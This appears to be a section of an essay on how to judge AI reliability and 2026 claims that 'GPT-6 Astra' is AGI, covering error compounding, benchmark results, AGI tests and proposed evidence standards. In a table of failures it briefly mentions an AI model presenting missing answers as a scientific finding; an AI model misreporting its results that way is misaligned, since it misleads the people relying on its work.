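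Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they solved every family of questions when one success in four tries was enough. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this measure, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Some of the smaller models did far worse, and one of the 18 scored 80 percentage points lower when it had to be consistently right than when one success was enough.

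Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. This makes sense if the model has misread the picture, because further reasoning then starts from the wrong facts.

The questions are not a fair sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes models look less reliable than they would on simple questions chosen at random.

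People make careless mistakes too. On SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning that includes trick questions, the human average is 83.7%, based on only nine people. Its creators once wrote on its website that people outperformed every model, but they have since crossed that out. A fair comparison on Humanity's First Exam would hold people to the same standard of consistency, and someone who counts mugs in hundreds of pictures will eventually miss one.

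### How errors add up

Small error rates add up over the steps of an ordinary job, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. If an agent has a 98% chance of completing each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 20 in a row is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, or 67%

To finish the whole job 95% of the time, a model would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time. A small improvement in its reliability on simple steps can therefore matter more to an employer than a large improvement on the hardest problems.

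Steps are independent if failing at one doesn't change the chance of failing at the others, and often they aren't. Suppose an agent has to read 20 invoices, and it reads 98% of invoice formats perfectly but always fails on the other 2%. If all 20 invoices come from the same supplier and have the same format, the agent gets the whole batch right 98% of the time. If they come from 20 suppliers with unrelated formats, the figure is back to 67%, even though the average reliability per invoice is still 98%.

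Retrying is also less useful when errors recur. Suppose a checker catches every mistake and lets the agent retry once. If the errors are random, each step now succeeds 99.96% of the time, and all 20 succeed 99% of the time. If the agent fails on the same formats every time, retrying achieves nothing.

Mistakes can also cause other mistakes. An agent that misreads a currency on the first page may get every later total wrong, so a measured failure rate of 2% per step could come from a few runs with many errors among many perfect ones. An agent can also finish the job despite a failed step if it notices the mistake and fixes it. The calculation above leaves out both possibilities.

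METR's results show that a real agent's repeated attempts at a task can be far from independent. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, an agent with six tries at each task would succeed every time on only one task in 64. Most of the uncertainty was about which tasks GPT-5 could do, rather than whether it would fail on a particular attempt.

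Astra's reported horizons support the same conclusion. If an agent made fatal mistakes at random, at a constant rate per hour of human work, a 50% chance of success on 12-hour tasks would imply a much higher chance on short tasks than METR's curve gives.

| Human time for the task | Success on METR's curve | Success with a constant rate of fatal mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% | 99% |
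| 70 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |

Astra apparently fails more short tasks than random slips would explain, which suggests that some short tasks are hard for it for reasons largely unrelated to length. The flat results on the Remote Labor Index are even harder to explain as an accumulation of small errors, which should have made longer projects fail more often.

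### Which failures involve unfamiliar tasks

The argument's second premise is that generative models fail outside their training distribution. A failure at paid work or a simple question supports this premise only if the model failed because the task was unfamiliar. Many of the failures above have a more likely explanation.

| Failure | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Miscounting the mugs in a picture | Perception |
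| Answering a question correctly on some tries but not others | Lapse in a skill the model has |
| Supplying an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one | Weak tools and no check of the result |
| Presenting missing answers as a scientific finding | Judgement |
| Making a cluttered chart despite many examples | Judgement, or poor learning from the examples |
| Reusing existing ideas in a research plan | Possibly difficulty with anything new |

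Humanity's First Exam provides the least support for the premise. The best models solved every family when they had several tries, so they were capable of solving them but did not do so consistently. Most of their errors involved pictures, but a new photograph of mugs is a very familiar kind of image. The training data may still rarely connect pictures with questions about which mugs lack steam. Researchers could test this by giving the model a written description of the scene, as they did with the pattern puzzles in Raven's matrices.

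Freelance projects are harder to classify. A request for a logo or a floor plan is ordinary, but operating design software through a series of screenshots may be rare in the training data. Some failures also come from other programs that the agents use. Brand and Burnham point out that agents in one early setup relied on a separate video generator, so their work had its weaknesses, such as garbled lettering. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, researchers could give agents the same project in a popular design program and in a newly written one with different commands. Professionals who know only the popular program could attempt both versions for comparison.

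Epoch AI's tests come closest to supporting the premise. Planning original research requires ideas that are not already in the literature, and the models tended to reuse existing ones. Epoch AI expects better of its employees, so the models are at least being compared with capable people. But those employees have spent months or years learning what the organisation considers interesting, while the models had only the prompt and the files. Some of the difference may therefore come from the models' lack of lasting learning. A new employee with the same files and one day to read them would be a better comparison.

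Tasks that an agent fails every time are a good place to look for the effects of unfamiliarity, because occasional lapses are unlikely to explain consistent failure. These tasks may simply be difficult, though. Changing one feature at a time would help separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, as in the experiments that moved easy programming problems into obscure languages.

Rapid improvement on the Remote Labor Index also does not settle whether models can handle work unlike their training data. The index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, so developers cannot train on them directly, but they can train on thousands of similar commissions. If that is how the automation rate reached 41.3%, the models improved because their training covered more of this kind of work. That would still count as progress under OpenAI's charter.

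## Claims that general intelligence has arrived, and the evidence that would show it

GPT-6 Astra did acceptable work on only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Even so, the president of its developer and the head of its chip supplier both said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or had virtually arrived.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to the Australian magazine Information Age. He expected that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether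 Astra qualifies.

Brockman did not formally declare that AGI had arrived. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets Brockman's remarks as a claim about how historians will divide up the period, not a report that Astra had passed a test for AGI.

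Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a blunter claim on X on 6 September: "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived." The rest of the post congratulated OpenAI and gave the number of Nvidia chips it had used and would soon add. Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*, notes that on an earnings call 11 days earlier Huang had called such milestones "kind of senseless". In March he had also said that AGI was here, defining it as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. His September post did not mention that definition, as Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

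Neither man named a definition, a test or a passing score, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Both companies also had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason to look for evidence elsewhere, though it does not make the claims false. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was "sort of" here, or close.

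### Older tests of general intelligence

The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, compared Astra's results with tests that people had proposed over the years. The table describes five of the older tests.

| Test | What the system has to do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game (Alan Turing, 1950) | Pass as a person in a typed conversation | Depends on how good the judge is at asking questions |
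| Lovelace test (2001) | Create something its designers cannot explain from its design | Designers often cannot explain a neural network's mistakes either |
| Coffee test (Steve Wozniak) | Go into an unfamiliar home and make coffee | Covers one chore and requires a robot |
| Robot student test | Take university courses alongside people and get a degree | Coursework is well represented in training data |
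| Employment test (Nils Nilsson, 2005) | Do the jobs that people do for pay | Takes a long time to run, and jobs change |

The Society had no evidence from Astra for the imitation game or the Lovelace test, so its comparison uses evidence from earlier GPT models. The Society acknowledges that researchers had not directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed parts of general intelligence. Physical tests such as the coffee test are difficult to apply because Astra has no body, so the result would depend on the robot as well as the model.

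The available evidence covered mathematics, computer use, programming, science and professional work, as well as the games of ARC-AGI-3. Some of the scores are hard to compare with human ability. For example, Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, but the exam consists of specialist questions from many fields, and no one person could answer most of them. Neither a low score nor a high one would therefore show whether a system can do what a typical adult does.

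The Society also warns against crediting Astra with other models' work. OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations within days of the AGI claims, but a more capable internal model had found the proof. Astra helped to formalise and check it, which is a different skill from finding it.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Marcus had already agreed to a more concrete test, a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and is much more optimistic about AI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they set out ten tasks. If a panel of judges finds that AI systems could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

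| Who can do the task | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Many ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel beyond its literal text; pick up a new video game within hours |
| Trained professionals | Write accurate short biographies; write legal briefs with no invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code; convert written proofs into a form a computer can check |
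| Very few people | Write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery |

The bet does not group the tasks this way, but the grouping shows that almost nobody could pass. The first two rows contain only seven tasks, so reaching eight requires at least one achievement that would put a person among the best in the world. Few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, yet Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the standard of a "well-educated adult" tangible.

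The standard is high because Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from two of Marcus's essays, one on criteria for AGI and one on AI that matches leading humans. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, and accuses critics of moving the goalposts. The accusation is unfair in one respect, because Marcus and Brundage agreed on the list long before Astra existed. But Forrester is right that failing the test would not show that a system falls short of ordinary human intelligence.

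The bet is also too lenient because it refers to "AI systems" in the plural, so one model could write the briefs, another could play the games, and Brundage would still win. *2025 in AI predictions* records a stricter version from Marcus, who forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

### The case that AGI arrived before Astra

Others think AGI arrived earlier than Brockman and Huang say it did. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because the language models of the time could do many tasks they had not been directly trained to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language".

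The argument depends on separating how general a system is from how well it performs. Early language models did most things badly, but users could ask them about almost anything. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. He accepts that language and reasoning can be separate in people, since someone with brain damage can lose the use of language and still do mathematics or play chess. But he sees no clean separation between the two in language models, which can also call on other programs for tasks they do badly.

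In a related 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no individual person has either. This is a strong reply to critics who dismiss a system over a single mistake, but a weaker one to critics who point to something that nearly everyone can do and the system cannot.

GPT-4, the leading model when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were writing, scored zero on four of the ten abilities in the Hendrycks assessment, which is a reason to doubt that a model with language ability will also have the others. The 2023 models qualified as AGI if the term only means a system that can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. But most people now use the term to mean a system that also has roughly human ability across that range, which those models lacked.

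Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, accepts that the human level is an arbitrary point. He told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark is a weak criticism, because a system that could do everything Goertzel can do would meet nearly every definition of AGI. In November 2026, according to Digg, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of his "minimal AGI" before 2028, which suggests he does not think even that has clearly arrived.

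### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

In 2025, after OpenAI released o3, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued on their site AI Snake Oil that whether AGI has arrived doesn't matter much, because AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded when it exploded, and which soon affected the war. They expect AGI to have neither a clear arrival nor such a quick effect. In their view, no particular level of ability has special significance, and even a very capable system changes the economy only as companies build products, train workers and reorganise, which took decades with electricity and computers.

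They also find a fault in each common type of definition:

- Definitions based on economic impact describe the world as well as the AI. Society will not let an AI run large medical experiments on people, so it could not do a medical researcher's whole job however able it was.
- Definitions based on what happens inside a system are hard to apply, because researchers cannot easily observe understanding.
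- Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to improve the scores without making the system more useful.

Each of these points has some force, but they do not make the question meaningless. The medical example combines ability with permission, and testers can separate the two by asking a system to plan an experiment that people then carry out. The Remote Labor Index already measures part of the ability to do paid work. A concept can also be useful without a sharp boundary. No exact number of words makes someone fluent in French, but an employer who needs a translator has good reason to test for fluency.

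AI that speeds up AI research is a faster route to large effects. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it could cause a sudden change and want early warning of such a change. But they point out that a system could have this ability without meeting a definition of AGI, or the reverse, which is a good reason to measure the ability separately. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will largely determine how fast its effects arrive.

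Financial markets are a rough check on the claim that declaring AGI changes little. On the first day of trading after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that real interest rates (rates after inflation) are a clearer signal than share prices. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors expected AGI to bring growth of 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%, but they were far lower.

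Halperin also cites Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point, on average, around major model releases. This suggests that investors did not expect an economic explosion. It is weak evidence about the models' ability, because low rates are consistent both with a system that is not AGI and with one that is AGI but will take decades to spread.

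For some years, a declaration of AGI would have had legal consequences, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft included a clause that AGI would trigger. The companies removed the clause in April 2026, and at Astra's launch Brockman said that the term was no longer tied to a contract. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a declaration is "not an actionable event" was therefore not quite true in 2025, but is closer to the truth now. The removal also means that using the term loosely has fewer legal consequences.

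### Seven conditions for good evidence

People who think AGI matters still need a way to tell whether a system has reached it. The disputes over Astra and the experiments on earlier models suggest seven conditions.

Testers should publish their definition of general intelligence, the kinds of task and the passing score before they begin. Otherwise people can change the definition to suit the results, as enthusiasts do when they drop an inconvenient test and critics do when they add a new one. But publishing a definition in advance does not make it a good one. Forrester, a consultancy, published its criteria in August 2025 and concluded in September 2026 that Astra was "barely competent" AGI. The lowest level in those criteria requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain and under close supervision", which is an odd standard for general intelligence.

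A test of general intelligence should use the same model for every task. If one model can do five of ten tasks and another can do the other five, AI can do all ten, but neither model can do more than half. The harness and settings should also stay the same, since a developer could otherwise build a separate harness for each task and supply much of the intelligence itself. The system may still choose among its own tools, as long as it has the same ones for every task.

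If the definition of general intelligence includes learning, some of the test tasks must be of kinds absent from the system's training. Independent testers should write these tasks after the developer has handed over the finished system. Keeping the questions private is not enough, since a developer can still train on thousands like them. The developer should also let auditors examine the training data, including the problems used in reinforcement learning. The other tasks can be familiar, since a person's working day is mostly routine.

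Testers comparing a system with people should give the people the same instructions and comparable tools, time and preparation, and should count those who give up. The system's failure means little if people fail too. Testers should also record any help the system receives, because a success means little if it had more help than people did. Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he spent three hours "babysitting" it. This would count as a success if testers checked only the finished playlists, but might count as a failure if they measured the time saved.

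A system with a 90% chance of doing a task on each independent attempt has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 66% chance of succeeding every time. A developer could honestly report either figure, so testers should report both to show the system's consistency as well as its best performance. They should hold people to the same standard.

Tests of general intelligence should require a system to reach a minimum on each ability, including perception and lasting learning, so that a high average cannot hide a missing ability. They should include pictures, sound and changing scenes. Lasting learning takes longer to test: testers could teach a system and a group of new employees the same unfamiliar job, give them other work for a month, and then measure how much of the job each remembers and whether either has lost earlier skills.

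An open search by critics can find failures that a fixed set of tasks misses. A system that fails 1% of a large pool of tasks still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 drawn at random, and its failures might all involve one ordinary skill. Critics are motivated to find that skill. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if people could not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

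This search needs a rule about which failures count, because opponents could make any person fail too, with optical illusions or questions about an unfamiliar culture. A reasonable rule would count a failure only if at least nine in ten ordinary adults succeed under the same conditions. The rule should be fixed in advance, even though the tasks are not, and the developer should not patch the system during the search. If well-funded opponents found no important failures after several months, that would be much better evidence of general intelligence than another high benchmark score.

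### Applying the conditions to GPT-6 Astra

| Condition | Evidence for Astra | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition fixed in advance | Brockman and Huang gave none | No |
| One system throughout | Many tests used Astra itself, but with different harnesses; some arguments rely on other models | Partly |
| Tasks absent from training | ARC Prize kept its test games private, but Astra may have practised on similar ones | Partly |
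| Matched human conditions | People and Astra both played the games without instructions, but people had less time to think | Partly |
| Consistency | Nearly perfect on the games with one harness; much less reliable on long computing tasks | Partly |
| Breadth | No published results across the full range of human abilities | No |
| Open search by opponents | Individual critics have tried, but neither claim came with an agreed search | No |

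ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to meeting the conditions, but it tests only one important ability, learning the rules of a small, predictable world by exploring it. ARC Prize stated this limit publicly before any system did well on the test, so nobody can fairly accuse it of changing its standard when it declined to call Astra AGI.

The evidence on other abilities is less clear. Some of it comes from OpenAI's own announcement, and TNW reports that Fortune found five figures there had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it invents facts, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The changes may have been ordinary corrections, but they are a reason to prefer results from independent testers. The best score for consistency on easy questions belongs to GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model with a similar name, so it is not evidence about the model that Brockman and Huang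 were discussing.

Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition. It easily qualifies under Agüera y Arcas's. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Nobody has shown that Astra does, and its results on freelance projects are evidence against it, even allowing for the specialised skills those projects require. For definitions that require every ordinary mental ability, the largest gap in the evidence is about lasting learning. Brockman considers it a detail whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or in a "scratchpad" of notes, and he is right that a definition based on behaviour should not depend on the mechanism. But the notes would have to work about as well as a person's memory over months of varied work, and nobody has published a test of whether Astra's do.
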